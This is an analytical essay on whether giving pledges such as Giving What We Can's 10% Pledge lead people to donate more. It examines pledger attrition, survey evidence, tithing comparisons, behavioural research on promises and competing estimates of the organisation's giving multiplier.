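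Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* has the series' most recent figures on how much people gave, which cover 2019. Even among respondents who said they were "earning to give", which means choosing a job for its salary in order to donate more, the median donation was only 4.58% of income, and about 30% gave at least 10%. The movement has changed a good deal since then, so the share who give 10% today could be higher or lower.

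The 10% figure does seem to influence how much people give. *EA Survey 2019 Series*, a longer write-up of the 2019 results, found a marked bump in the number of donors giving around 10% of their income. Without a standard, donors would have no obvious reason to cluster there rather than at 8% or 12%. The pledge may have caused the bump, or people may just like the figure because of its history as a tithe.

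Effective altruists look much better by Singer's standard. At any income up to about $151,000, someone who gives 3.23% gives at least the amount recommended in the 2019 Giving Scale, if the money goes to fighting extreme poverty. The typical respondent in 2018 could therefore have fallen short of the movement's usual benchmark but still given more than Singer publicly recommends.

### What happens when churches ask for a tenth

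Effective altruists have promoted giving 10% for 17 years. Christians have done so for centuries, and their experience gives some idea of how many people follow a strict standard once it is familiar.

Tithing is most common among members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, often called Mormons. In a 2011 Pew Research Center survey, 79% of American Mormons said they gave a tenth of their earnings to the church. The rate is much lower among other American Christians. The Barna Group, a Christian polling firm, found that 24% of evangelicals tithed in 2007, compared with 5% of all American adults. Catholics, whose church rarely insists on a fixed percentage, generally give a smaller share of their income than Protestants.

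None of these figures is very reliable. People described their own generosity, and some call any regular gift to their church a tithe, whatever its size. Barna uses a strict definition of "evangelical" that fits fewer than one American in ten, so its 24% probably comes from a small number of respondents. Pew surveyed only people who still called themselves Mormons, so it missed those who had left over the church's demands and would have lowered the average. Church accounts, which don't depend on anyone's memory, suggest that members of American Protestant denominations give their churches an average of 2% to 3% of their income. That average includes members who never attend and leaves out gifts to other charities.

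The difference between Mormons and evangelicals is too large for these problems to explain. Both learn that God asks for a tenth of their income. But Mormons meet a local leader every year to declare whether they have paid a full tithe, and those who haven't can't normally enter the church's temples, where its most important ceremonies take place. Evangelical churches mostly teach the tithe and leave paying it to each member's conscience, as Giving What We Can does with its pledge. Evangelicals are about as likely to give at least 10% as effective altruists who work full time.

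A 10% norm can raise a substantial amount even if only a quarter of a community follows it. If all evangelicals earned the same, the quarter or so who tithe would give 2.4% of the group's income, and a 5% norm would need 48% of people to follow it to raise as much. It is less clear whether a secular movement could get a quarter of the public, rather than a quarter of its own supporters, to give that much. Evangelicals hear about tithing in church from childhood, among friends and relatives who also believe in it. The median age of people who took the 10% Pledge in 2023 or 2024 was 27, and many of them may not know anyone else who has taken it.

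## Do people keep their pledges, and what holds them to it?

Giving What We Can has no way to enforce the 10% Pledge. Its researchers' best guess is that only about 40% of 10% pledgers gave to highly effective charities in 2023. That figure rests on a handful of survey answers and could easily be too low. But even on the most favourable reading of the same surveys, more than a quarter of pledgers gave nothing to such charities that year.

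### Publicity, reminders and a way out

Giving What We Can says on its sign-up page, *Pledge to give*, that the promise is "enforced solely by your own conscience". It explains elsewhere that the pledge is a serious commitment that people make to themselves and display in public, not a pledge in the sense that American tax authorities use.

Giving What We Can publishes a list of its members' names. Its page *Why are the names of pledged members made public?* compares the list to a petition or a demonstration, and adds that openness helps members stick to their commitments. Members can ask to appear anonymously or under a pseudonym. Because the list contains only names, someone who looks up a colleague can learn that they made the pledge, but not whether they have donated. Publishing names may therefore make people think hard before they sign, but it puts little pressure on them to keep giving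 ten years later.

The orange diamond has the same limitation. In *What’s the small orange diamond emoji 🔸?*, Giving What We Can asks members to put the symbol beside their names on social media to make the pledge better known. Jeff Kaufman supported the idea in *Signaling with Small Orange Diamonds* (2024), arguing that generous giving can't become normal if everyone keeps it private. He and his wife are among the very few pledgers who also publish a list of their donations, which readers can check against the promise.

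But in *10 percent pledge*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter called the diamond a blunt tool that could create unhelpful social pressure and make the forum feel slightly more like a cult. Another was surprised that some people who had argued for giving 10% weren't displaying the diamond.

Giving What We Can's private methods come closer to checking what people give. Members have an online dashboard that automatically records donations made through the organisation's own platform, and they enter any others by hand. Once a year the organisation reviews members' giving and asks them to update their records. Its *How do you keep track of whether I follow through on my commitment?* says this is optional, though the organisation asks members who would rather not share figures to confirm that they kept the pledge. Its *Everything you always wanted to know about the Pledge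 but were afraid to ask* describes these follow-ups, together with the public promise, as another "layer of accountability".

Members can also leave. Giving What We Can's *How permanent is a giving pledge?* compares the pledge to a marriage, which people enter with firm intent and arrange their lives around, knowing it might end. The organisation accepts two reasons for withdrawing. One is hardship, when a member can't give the promised amount and still live reasonably well. The other is an opportunity to do more good, such as founding a nonprofit that will take all of a member's savings. Convenience doesn't qualify. The organisation suggests a Trial Pledge for anyone who thinks a pledge must never be broken.

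Members can leave by filling out one online form, and Giving What We Can's *How can I resign or unpledge for my pledge?* says that their names then come off the public list. Around 50 people a year end their pledges. If no other members dropped out, more than 99% would stay each year.

### How quickly the records thin out

The donation records are much less encouraging. Whitfield looked at how many 10% pledgers recorded any gift in each year after they signed, and fitted this curve to about ten years of data:

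*P*(*t*) = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^*t*

Here *t* is the number of years since the pledge began. In the first year, when *t* is zero, the two parts add up to 59.4%. The second part then shrinks by 48% every year, while the first part never changes.

| Years since pledging | Pledgers who record a gift |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 28% |

So most of the loss comes early. People who keep recording their donations seem to give about as much as before, roughly $8,500 a year among those who signed between 2020 and 2023. Together, these results reversed the organisation's previous finding that donations per pledger, counting dropouts, stayed level or rose. Members who joined between 2009 and 2012 gave more over time, but Whitfield excluded them as unrepresentative of later members.

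Kaufman, who disclosed that his wife used to be president of Giving What We Can, had already charted data from the previous evaluation, with a separate line for each year's new members. Reporting fell steeply at first and then more slowly, as in Whitfield's curve, but in Kaufman's chart it kept falling. He put the later losses at roughly 2% to 6% a year, depending on where one thinks the initial drop ends. People who joined from about 2015 onwards dropped out of the records faster than earlier members.

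This difference matters a great deal over a whole career. On Whitfield's curve, 28% of pledgers are still recording gifts after 35 years. If 29% were recording gifts after five years and 4% of the remainder stopped each year after that, only about 9% would be left. Nobody can check which figure is closer to the truth, because the oldest pledges are only 17 years old. Whitfield recognised that the share might start falling again, but thought the remaining donors might also give more, and assumed these effects would roughly cancel out.

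Giving What We Can found in its 2025 evaluation that pledgers seem to be dropping out faster than it had estimated, and that those who stay seem to be increasing their giving.

Better records may explain some of the faster attrition. Members can record a regular donation on the dashboard, say $200 a month to a charity, and until recently the entry repeated until they cancelled it, even if they had stopped giving. Entries like this made up about 20% of the relevant pledge donations in 2023 and 2024. The organisation now counts them only if the member has confirmed them within the past year, so some members who had stopped giving long before would only now appear to drop out.

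The 2025 evaluation also found that people who took a Trial Pledge before a 10% Pledge were much more likely to keep recording gifts than the average 10% pledger. A trial may help people form the habit. It also weeds out people who find they don't like giving away that much money and might otherwise have taken the 10% Pledge and lapsed.

### Who stops recording and who stops giving

Someone can keep the pledge without recording their donations on the dashboard. When Kaufman published his charts, several readers replied that they were still giving but had stopped reporting it. One had kept the pledge for ten years and recorded almost nothing. Another preferred to fund unusual one-off projects rather than registered charities, though these didn't always add up to 10%. But people who comment on the charts are probably more committed than most, so Giving What We Can needed to ask the pledgers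 who hadn't commented.

A survey asked a sample of pledgers about their giving in 2023. Only about 10% of those who had recorded no donations that year answered, compared with 37% of the others in the sample. Of the 48 respondents with no recorded donations, 28 had given and 20 had not. On average, these 48 had given $4,500 that Giving What We Can didn't know about. If all of the about 5,300 pledgers with no recorded donations had given the same average amount, Giving What We Can would have been missing almost $25 million in donations, which Whitfield found implausible.

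So the researchers tried again with 50 of the non-recorders who had ignored the first survey. They emailed all 50 and also contacted 25 of them on LinkedIn. Six people gave a figure, and all six said zero. Two more said they had given, but one didn't know how much of it had gone to highly effective charities, and the other could answer only to the best of their knowledge. Whitfield left those two out.

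About 65% of people who pledged before 2023 recorded nothing that year. The share who really gave depends on what one assumes about the non-recorders who ignored the first survey:

| Assumption | Pledgers who gave in 2023 |
|---|---|
| None of them gave, like the six | About 40% |
| A quarter gave, which counts the two Whitfield left out | About 53% |
| They gave as often as those who answered | About 73% |

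Whitfield thinks the truth is near the top row. Owning up to a broken promise is unpleasant, so people who had given had more reason to answer than people who hadn't, and yet nobody in the second survey reported a definite gift. That is a sensible inference, but eight people are too few to establish it. (The evaluation goes on to put the share who may *not* be giving at 40%. By its own figures it should be 60%.)

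These numbers don't measure how many people keep the pledge. The table counts a pledger who gave $50, as long as it went to a highly effective charity. But giving nothing for a year doesn't necessarily break the pledge, since members can make up a missed year later, and many pledgers are young. Most people who answered the second survey said they either intended to give in future or had no income to give from. Whitfield still thinks a meaningful share of those who gave nothing may have quietly abandoned the pledge.

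On Whitfield's reading, about 5,000 pledgers gave nothing in 2023, roughly a hundred times as many as resign in a year. People who stop giving seldom resign, because that would mean admitting to themselves that they had given up, when they could still plan to start again.

### Is the member count misleading?

The public list and the membership total therefore include thousands of people who may not be giving. Vasco Grilo, who had criticised The Life You Can Save's 1% rate as too low, thought Giving What We Can should be clearer about this, and first raised it by email in April 2024. In data from February 2023, 35% of pledgers had never recorded a donation, and about 44% had recorded less than $100 a year. Leaving out the most recent pledgers barely changed the 35% figure.

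When Whitfield's evaluation came out in June 2025, Grilo repeated the complaint publicly. The website then described 9,840 lifetime members and 1,117 trial pledgers as a giving community of 10,957. Grilo suspected that readers would assume nearly all of them were keeping their pledges, when perhaps only a third had recorded a gift in 2024. He suggested writing instead that 9,840 people "have pledged to donate" at least a tenth.

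Whitfield replied that the website accurately reported how many people had taken the pledge. Giving What We Can had never required anyone to record donations, and some of its most engaged members didn't. He saw no reason to think a typical reader would assume that 90% of pledgers were giving. The organisation couldn't publish the number who were fulfilling the pledge because it had no reliable estimate.

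Publishing a count of pledges is reasonable, and Whitfield is right that the count was correct, but the wording around it also matters. By September 2026 the total had reached 11,222, and Giving What We Can was inviting visitors to join the "individuals who are living up to their values", a phrase that describes what people do after they sign. If Whitfield's best guess is right, more than half of the pledgers he studied gave nothing to highly effective charities in 2023, so Grilo has the stronger argument about that phrase.

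His wording would probably do the organisation very little harm. A large membership may persuade a few more people to join, but Frey and Meier found only a small effect when they told students that many others gave. Giving What We Can could still say that more than 11,000 people have made the promise.

### Promising now and paying later

In *The Pledging Puzzle*, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021) suggest that some people promise money and then don't give it because a promise is a polite way to say no. Refusing someone to their face is unpleasant, and people tend to care less about discomfort next week than about discomfort today. Suppose breaking a promise feels 5% worse than refusing outright, but a person gives next week's feelings only 90% of the weight of today's. The broken promise then counts for about 0.95 times as much as a refusal (1.05 × 0.9), so this person will promise now and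 back out later.

They tested this with students in San Diego, who attended two sessions a week apart. At the first session, the experimenters asked each student to donate $5 to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households in Africa. One group could give immediately or refuse. A second could promise to give at the next session or refuse. A third could give immediately, promise or refuse. The experimenters told everyone who promised that they would be asked again the following week, and that their decision would become final only then.

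| Options | Gave at once | Promised | Promisers who backed out | Gave in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give now or refuse | 31% | – | – | 31% |
| Promise or refuse | – | 66% | 47% | 35% |
| Give now, promise or refuse | 21% | 48% | 71% | 35% |

The figures for the second and third groups are for students who received no thank-you note. Allowing promises more than doubled the number of people who said yes, but it raised the share who actually gave by only about four percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who promised when they could have given on the spot were especially likely to back out.

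Andreoni and Serra-Garcia emailed some promisers a short thank-you note within hours of their promise, a week before they had to decide. In the group with all three options, the note cut the share who backed out from 71% to 48% and brought final giving to about 46%, though the drop in broken promises fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Students who got the note didn't like the charity any less, but they said they felt more pressure to donate, so the note seems to have worked partly by making it more embarrassing to back out.

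Promising a tenth of one's income for life is a much bigger decision than promising $5. Most people make it at a computer with nobody waiting for an answer, so fewer probably sign just to escape an awkward moment. But the thank-you note is encouraging for Giving What We Can, since it cost little and reached people who were undecided. It makes the most sense to try it on new pledgers, because most of the losses come in the first three years.

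Making a promise more precise can also help. In the working paper *Promises undone*, Toke Fosgaard and Adriaan Soetevent studied people who could donate by mobile phone after a collector had gone. The collectors asked some people to name an exact amount, and for others they also wrote the amount down and signed it. Most people who said they would give never did. Those who had named an amount were more likely to follow through, and the more formal the promise, the closer the gift came to the promised amount. But 45% of people refused to name an amount, and they gave less.

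Promises work much better when keeping them takes no further effort. In *Give more tomorrow*, Breman (2011) ran two experiments with monthly donors to a charity. In one, 1,134 donors were randomly assigned to be asked to increase their gift either immediately or starting two months later. The average increase was 32% higher among those who could wait, and later data showed that the difference lasted.

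Hardly anyone took Giving What We Can's own Give More Tomorrow pledge, but Breman's donors had an easier task. They had already chosen a charity and set up the payments, so they only had to agree to a larger sum. A student who promises to start after graduation has to remember the promise, choose a charity and arrange the first payment, just as they start paying rent and student debt out of their salary.

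### Deciding what counts as income

A pledger can also technically keep the pledge while giving less, by using a narrower definition of income. In the earlier example of a $60,000 salary, counting only after-tax income reduces the donation by $1,300 a year. One might expect people to choose the definition that lets them give less.

Mormons are a good test because their church lets members decide what counts as income for the tithe. A church member explains for Religion News Service that even at the yearly meeting about tithing, bishops aren't supposed to ask whether members calculated it before or after tax.

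In *Does Where You Stand Depend on Where You Sit?*, the economists Dahl and Ransom surveyed 1,200 members of the church. People were reluctant to discuss what they paid, so the researchers asked about imaginary cases instead. One case, reported in GBH's *What the IRS Could Learn From Mormons* (2012), was a $500 Christmas present from one's parents. They then compared the answers with each person's finances. If people bend the rules to suit themselves, those who would save money by leaving an item out should be more likely to say it doesn't count.

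Dahl and Ransom found "surprisingly little evidence" of this. Members' finances did influence their answers more where it was less clear what counted as income, but most of the time they seem to have been trying to work out the right answer.

The result suggests that Giving What We Can should worry less about members who cheat on the definition of income than about members who stop giving altogether, though Mormons who believe that God knows what they earn may be more scrupulous than other people. It also supports giving definite guidance on hard cases, as the organisation does for students, the unemployed and people with large savings, because self-interest has more influence when the rules are ambiguous.

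The annual meeting seems to help more directly. The church member writing for Religion News Service had fallen behind and logged on one December morning to catch up before the deadline. The member made the payment but got much less pleasure from it than from other kinds of giving. A secular movement that copied the meeting might collect more from its members, but fewer people might want to belong.

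### Promises by the very rich

In 2010 Bill and Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge, which asks billionaires to give away more than half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. More than 250 individuals, couples and families have signed. Like the 10% Pledge, it is a moral commitment with no legal force, but it sets no annual amount, so a signatory can give nothing for decades and still keep it.

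In 2025, the Institute for Policy Studies, an American think tank that campaigns against inequality, found that 8 of the 22 American signatories who had died had given away at least half of their fortunes, either before death or through their wills. Among living Americans who signed in the first year, only one couple, John and Laura Arnold, had done so. Living signatories still have time to keep their promise, so the record of those who died is more worrying.

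Rising fortunes are part of the difficulty. The institute found that the 2010 signatories who were still billionaires had become 283% richer since signing, before adjusting for inflation. At that rate, a fortune of $2 billion in 2010 would now be about $7.7 billion. Giving away half would mean giving $3.8 billion, nearly twice the original fortune. People who mean to give but wait for the right opportunity can fall further behind every year, even while making very large donations.

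The institute also found that the first signatories had given about four-fifths of their donations to private foundations. American foundations generally have to spend only about 5% of their assets a year, so a signatory can fulfil the pledge long before most of the money reaches a working charity.

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. These pledges are revocable too. A founder with $5 billion who kept this promise would donate $4 billion, about fifty years of the donations that people now record with Giving What We Can, at a little over $80 million a year. So whether one such founder follows through could matter more than whether all the ordinary pledgers do.

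Well-known founders face pressure that ordinary pledgers don't. Journalists and critics will ask what became of the money, as the Institute for Policy Studies did with the Giving Pledge, whereas nobody is likely to investigate a teacher who stops giving $5,000 a year. But that attention may not last for decades, and a founder who decides at seventy to leave everything to their children can ignore it.

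### What binding terms would change

According to *When Donors Back Out* (2015), a charity in the United States can legally enforce a pledge that meets the requirements of a contract. The rules vary between states, and it isn't always clear which state's law applies when the donor and the charity are in different states. Whether a pledge is enforceable depends largely on how formal it was and what the two sides intended. As of 2015, courts had recently become more willing to enforce pledges.

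Legal enforcement suits a donor who promises a hospital $1 million for a new wing, but the 10% Pledge in its present form specifies no charity or fixed sum, so no charity could show that a pledger owed it anything. Giving What We Can could ask members to sign a contract with it instead, but it would then have to demand their tax returns and sue those who gave less than they had pledged.

A pledge to give the proceeds from selling a company is easier to enforce, since the sale happens once and leaves a paper trail. Founders Pledge has used legally binding commitments for such pledges. Rich donors can go further by giving away shares before any sale, for example to a donor-advised fund, an account from which they recommend grants to charities. They can't take the shares back, even if they change their minds or divorce. But they can leave the money in the fund for years before any of it reaches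 a charity.

Binding terms would also remove the exceptions that Giving What We Can allows. A pledger who fell ill, or who wanted to put all their savings into a promising new charity, would need a court or a carefully written contract to release them. Knowing this, many people would refuse to sign. If a revocable pledge kept 30% of its signatories giving and a binding one kept 90%, the binding one would raise more only if it attracted more than a third as many people. It might well attract too few, since nearly half the people in Fosgaard and Soetevent's experiment wouldn't even name an amount, and students at one American college balked when One for the World asked for a payment card in advance.

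The standing order that Ord mentioned is a milder way for people to bind themselves, and it can outlast the pledge. Giving What We Can removes members from its list when they resign, but any recurring donations continue until they cancel those too.

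## How much extra giving does a pledge cause?

A 10% Pledge adds nothing to what charities receive if the pledger would have given the same money to the same charities anyway. Giving What We Can therefore tries to estimate its counterfactual giving, meaning the donations that would not have happened without the organisation. Its best guess is that the average 10% pledger donates about $100,000 between signing and retiring, and that about $15,000 of this is extra money for highly effective charities.

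### From $100,000 to $15,000

Whitfield begins with the pledgers who record their donations, who give $8,491 a year on average. He multiplies this by the share of pledgers who record anything in each year, which falls from 59% to about 28%. He then adds up the results over 35 years, since people join at about 30 on average and he assumes they retire at 65. That comes to $88,199 per pledger, which he adjusts in four steps:

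| Adjustment | Value | Amount left | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add gifts that pledgers don't record | × 1.14 | $100,600 | Pledgers' survey answers |
| Count later gifts for less | 3.5% a year | $60,960 | British government guidance |
| Keep only gifts to highly effective charities | × 0.77 | $47,192 | Whitfield's sorting of the recipients |
| Keep only gifts that wouldn't have happened anyway | × 0.33 | $15,446 | Pledgers' survey answers |

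The starting figure is mostly a forecast, because on Whitfield's curve about two-thirds of a pledger's lifetime donations come after the tenth year, beyond the data he used to fit it. The final figure depends less on those years, because the second adjustment reduces their weight. If 4% of the remaining donors stopped giving every year after the fifth, which is within the range Kaufman found, the $15,446 would fall to about $12,000.

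Whitfield classified the 100 organisations that received the most money from pledgers, and a random 30 of the others, by whether they were highly effective. An organisation qualified if Giving What We Can supported it, if another careful evaluator recommended it, or if it did important work to promote effective giving. Highly effective organisations received 91% of the money that went to the top 100, but only 52% of the money that went to the others. Whitfield counted only donations to highly effective organisations, so a gift to a good local hospital adds nothing, and a gift to a charity that barely qualifies counts as much as the same gift to the best one.

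The last adjustment is the largest in proportion and the hardest to check. Giving What We Can asked pledgers how much they would have given if they had never come across the organization. Their answers implied that it caused 37% of ordinary pledgers' donations and 14% of the largest donors', or 33% of the money overall. These figures assume that the organization had half as much influence on people who didn't answer as on people who did. Whitfield admits he has no strong reason for choosing a half.

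Many pledgers may not know how much they would have given without the pledge. Someone who signed at 22 has never earned a salary without it, and so has to guess. Some will give the organisation too much credit because they like it, and others too little because they like to think they were always generous.

Even so, the answers suggest that pledgers aren't typical of the public. If a person gives 10% of their income and a third of that is extra, they would otherwise have given 6.7%, more than three times the usual 2%. Smaller donors credited Giving What We Can with a larger share of their giving, mostly between 55% and 70%. If 67% is extra, someone who gives 10% would otherwise have given 3.3%. So a model that assumes new pledgers would otherwise have given 2% attributes more giving to the pledge than pledgers do.

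The surveys may also miss some of Giving What We Can's influence on *where* people give. Among donors who hadn't pledged and who said the organisation made no difference to how much they gave in 2024, 40% said it had influenced their first gift to a high-impact charity.

### Why the estimates moved

A giving multiplier is the number of dollars that an organisation causes to go to highly effective charities for each dollar it spends. Giving What We Can's *Our impact* explains that a result below 1 would mean its funders could do more good by giving to those charities directly. The organisation has published three sets of results:

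| Period | Multiplier | On pessimistic assumptions | Per 10% Pledge | Per Trial Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | 30x | 9x | $24,000 | $2,000 |
| 2023–2024 | 6x | 0.9x | $15,000 | $2,000 |
| 2025 | 7x | – | $15,000 | $5,000 |

Whitfield estimated pledgers' extra giving for 2023 and 2024 in two ways. He put the expected lifetime donations of people who joined in those years at $21.6 million, and the donations existing pledgers made then at $19.3 million. Adding the two would count the same gifts twice over time, so he took the average, $20.4 million. He added $7.0 million in extra giving by other donors who used the organisation's website, and subtracted $3.9 million for what the staff might have donated if they had taken better-paid jobs. That left $23.5 million, six times the organisation's costs of $3.9 million.

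The multiplier fell from 30x mostly because costs rose from about $760,000 a year to $2 million while the number of new 10% Pledges fell by about 40%. Part of the increase in costs was a one-off expense for separating from the parent charity. With the old costs, the multiplier would have been about 17x. Whitfield also left out about $20 million in donations from the largest donors who hadn't pledged, because his survey of them found that Giving What We Can had very little influence on how much they gave.

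The estimated value of a pledge fell for a different reason. *GWWC's 2020–2022 impact evaluation (executive summary)* found that average giving rose with length of membership, but Whitfield's newer data showed the opposite. This change alone cut the estimate by about 35%, and his changes to the other inputs roughly cancelled each other out. He doesn't think pledges made in 2023 were worth less than those made in 2021.

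In 2025 the multiplier rose slightly, to 7x. Giving What We Can estimates that it produced $16 million for highly effective charities and cost its funders $2.3 million. The value of a 10% Pledge remained about $15,000, despite the faster attrition.

The pessimistic result of 0.9x is less alarming than it looks, because Whitfield got it by choosing a sceptic's value for every input at once. He assumed, for example, that the staff could have earned four times their salaries elsewhere and donated half. Several outsiders had told him that even his best guess, twice their salaries, was too high. If he had used that best guess and kept every other pessimistic assumption, the multiplier would have been about 2x.

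The survey answers could also be quite wrong without changing the conclusion that the organisation raises more than it spends. Given Whitfield's other best guesses for 2023 and 2024, it would have only broken even if donors had overstated its influence by a factor of about three and a half.

### What a Trial Pledge leads to

The Trial Pledge is the closest thing Giving What We Can has to a moderate standard, since people can start at 1% of their income. Whitfield estimated that in 2023 and 2024 the average Trial Pledge caused $637 of extra giving to highly effective charities while it lasted. About one in ten then led to a 10% Pledge, valued at $15,446, which adds roughly $1,550 per Trial Pledge. So about 70% of the $2,185 total came from the few people who moved up to the 10% Pledge.

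The estimate rose to $5,000 in 2025 because retention was higher among people who had moved up from a Trial Pledge. If nothing else in the calculation had changed, each of these people would have to cause about $44,000 of extra giving, nearly three times the average. Kestrel, commenting on *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* (Whitfield, 2026), welcomed the correction because many of the most engaged donors they knew had started with a Trial Pledge.

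Self-selection could explain all of this apparently good evidence for starting small. Imagine 100 people, of whom ten will give a tenth of their income for life whichever pledge they see first. If an organisation offers them only the 10% Pledge, perhaps 30 sign and 20 soon drop out, so only a third stay. If it offers the Trial Pledge first, all 100 might sign, and only the ten would move up to the 10% Pledge. Every 10% pledger would then stay, but they would be the same ten people. The trial would have added only what the other 90 gave while it lasted.

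The truth is probably somewhere in between, since some people must discover during a trial that they can live well on 95% of their income. For his pessimistic estimate, Whitfield counted only people who took the 10% Pledge within a year of their latest trial ending, which lowered the rate from 10.0% to 7.2%. That figure still includes people who would have taken the pledge without a trial. He has suggested asking trial pledgers how much the trial influenced them.

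Even at $5,000 each, it takes three Trial Pledges to equal one 10% Pledge. The organisation advises people who recruit pledgers to credit themselves with only $10,000 for each 10% Pledge and $2,000 for each Trial Pledge, leaving the rest for the later work of keeping pledgers and persuading them to move up. On those figures, a recruiter would need five new Trial Pledges to make up for losing one 10% Pledge.

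### Checks from outside

Giving What We Can is evaluating itself, and says it does so partly to inform potential funders. Its staff wrote the survey questions, chose how much weight to give each survey and decided which charities count as effective. But they also published their spreadsheets and code, and cut their own headline figure by four-fifths, which an organisation interested only in fundraising would probably not have done.

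The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which studies which causes to prioritise and advises donors, made a separate estimate for 2025. It relied on data from Giving What We Can (GWWC), but had declined to let GWWC evaluate it in 2024, to avoid a conflict of interest. *GWWC's giving multiplier* estimated that each additional dollar spent on promoting pledges would raise about $13 for GiveWell's top charities. An updated spreadsheet, *GWWC Cost-Effectiveness*, lowered this to $10.

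CEARCH credited Giving What We Can with 45% of pledgers' donations, compared with Whitfield's 33%, based partly on evidence from outside the organisation. It also assumed larger average annual donations per pledger, including those who give nothing. But it valued a 10% Pledge at only $8,659, because it treated a lifetime of giving as worth 8.4 years of donations today and counted only part of any gift to a charity less effective than GiveWell's best. It valued a Trial Pledge at $1,117, not counting anyone who later took the 10% Pledge.

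The $10 estimate now looks too high. CEARCH predicted 1,095 new 10% Pledges for 2025, which was almost exactly right, but it assumed that costs would stay at their 2020–2022 level of about $700,000 a year, and they were actually $2.3 million. Putting the actual cost into the spreadsheet and changing nothing else lowers the return on an additional dollar to about $3.

CEARCH also checked whether giving increases over time. When it compared people who had joined in the same year, giving rose by only $35 a year, too small an increase to distinguish from zero. It also found that earlier members gave more than later ones, which helps explain why the first evaluation was too optimistic.

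In *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can*, Vasco Grilo (2025) tried to improve on Whitfield's forecast by fitting a separate trend to each year's new members. Grilo got a higher value of $21,400 to $24,000 per pledge, and a multiplier of 8x to 9x. The result depends on which members one expects future pledgers to resemble. Average donations from people who joined between 2019 and 2022 fell by 11% to 29% a year, while donations from people who joined in three of the first four years rose. Grilo gave more weight to groups with more years of data and larger donations, which favours the older ones. The recent groups have had little time to get past the first few years, when most people drop out, so their giving may yet level off.

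Reasonable estimates can be far apart. Grilo's earlier *My impact assessment of Giving What We Can* (2023) put the value at $46,600 per pledge, with a range from $7,090 to $71,300. Half of the extra money came from 2.75% of pledgers. By his figures, the pledge led them to give an average of about $850,000 extra each, compared with about $24,000 for everyone else. An average pledge value therefore describes hardly any pledgers, and a few unusual donors can change it.

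Grilo also disagrees with Giving What We Can about how high the multiplier should be. He argues that the organisation should keep spending until an extra dollar raises only about one dollar. A high multiplier would then suggest that it is spending too little. Whitfield agrees that a 30x multiplier probably meant missed opportunities, but he wants at least 5x, both on average and from new activities such as conference booths.

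Whitfield's reason is that the multiplier treats all effective charities as equally good, but few donors do. Someone who cares only about global health, which received 48% of pledge donations in 2025, would value a 7x multiplier at a little over 3x. Grilo's rule is correct if the multiplier captures everything and is reliable. But this estimate depends heavily on what pledgers imagine they would have done without the pledge, so a margin of safety makes sense, though 5x is a large one.

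### What a randomised test would look like

None of these estimates compares pledgers with similar people whom chance kept from pledging. Giving What We Can has run one randomised trial of its pledges, but it tested the layout of a web page. From April to July 2021, visitors saw one of three versions, as *Pledge page (options trial)* describes:

| Layout | Visits that led to a click on a pledge |
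|---|---|
| All three pledges in boxes, with 10% in the middle | 2.2% |
| All three pledges in boxes, with 1% in the middle | 1.7% |
| Only the 10% Pledge in a box, with the others listed below | 2.7% |

The page that gave the 1% pledge the best position got the fewest clicks. Perhaps people who had come to promise 10% saw an easier choice and put off deciding. But nearly 8,000 visits produced only about 175 clicks, and the differences from the usual page could easily be due to chance. The trial didn't record which pledge people clicked on, whether they completed it or what they gave afterwards.

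Testing the effect of the pledge itself with a randomized experiment would require an enormous mailing list. The experiment would invite a random half of the list to sign and then compare how much the two halves give. Suppose the invitation persuades an extra two people in a hundred to sign, and each gives $1,500 a year more as a result. The average difference between the groups is then $30 a person. If annual giving has a standard deviation of $5,000, the test would need more than 400,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably.

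Studying people who have already decided to sign would be much easier. Giving What We Can could ask them to join a study in which half pledge at once and half wait a year. If 60 percentage points more of the first group held a pledge during that year, the average difference in giving would be $900, and about 500 people in each group would be enough to detect it. The organisation gets about that many new pledgers in a year. Some of those who waited would lose interest, and charities would lose their donations, but the organisation would learn how much of the giving depends on the pledge.

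The same method could separate the effect of the Trial Pledge from self-selection. The organisation would offer undecided people one of the two pledges at random, then ask everyone, including those who signed nothing, what they gave over the next several years. If the people who were offered the trial gave more in total, self-selection couldn't explain the difference.

### Beside the largest funders

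About 20,000 donors and pledgers record just over $80 million a year with Giving What We Can, roughly $4,000 each on average. Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker, works with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, on 30 November 2026, that the two had now committed a total of $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028. That is an average of $1.5 billion a year, nearly 19 times what Giving What We Can's donors and pledgers record across all causes. The $16 million that Giving What We Can says it caused in 2025 is about 1% of that annual average.

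Pledging is still worthwhile despite this comparison. If all of that $16 million had gone to mosquito nets, it would have saved about 2,900 lives at GiveWell's estimated cost per life, and those lives matter just as much when somebody else is saving many more. If Giving What We Can ever reached its goal of a million pledgers together giving $3 billion a year, they would give twice as much as Coefficient Giving has committed to GiveWell's recommendations in an average year.

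Large funders still affect what a pledge can achieve. Reid accepts that more money lowers the value of each additional dollar, but he expects GiveWell to keep finding far more good opportunities than it can fund. He also expects much more philanthropic money to arrive in the coming years, so he wants to save lives now, while it costs less. If he is right, Whitfield's 3.5% annual discount rate may be too low for a pledge that people fulfil over 35 years. At 10%, the average pledge would be worth about $8,100 instead of $15,446.

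Pledges may also do good that doesn't show up as donations. Some pledgers go on to work on important problems, persuade their friends to give or start charities. Thousands of small donors are also unlikely to stop giving all at once, as a single large funder can. Giving What We Can leaves such effects out of its multiplier. CEARCH adds 10% for people who move into useful careers and another 10% for help to other organisations that promote effective giving, but its spreadsheet cites no evidence for either figure.

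The effect on careers could be much larger than that. Kaufman roughly guessed in 2022 that one priority career was worth 300 pledges. At that ratio, the pledge would do twice as much good if it led one signatory in 300 into such a career. CEARCH's 10% would correspond to one in 3,000. These rates would be very hard to tell apart, because people who promise a tenth of their income for life might have chosen such a career anyway.
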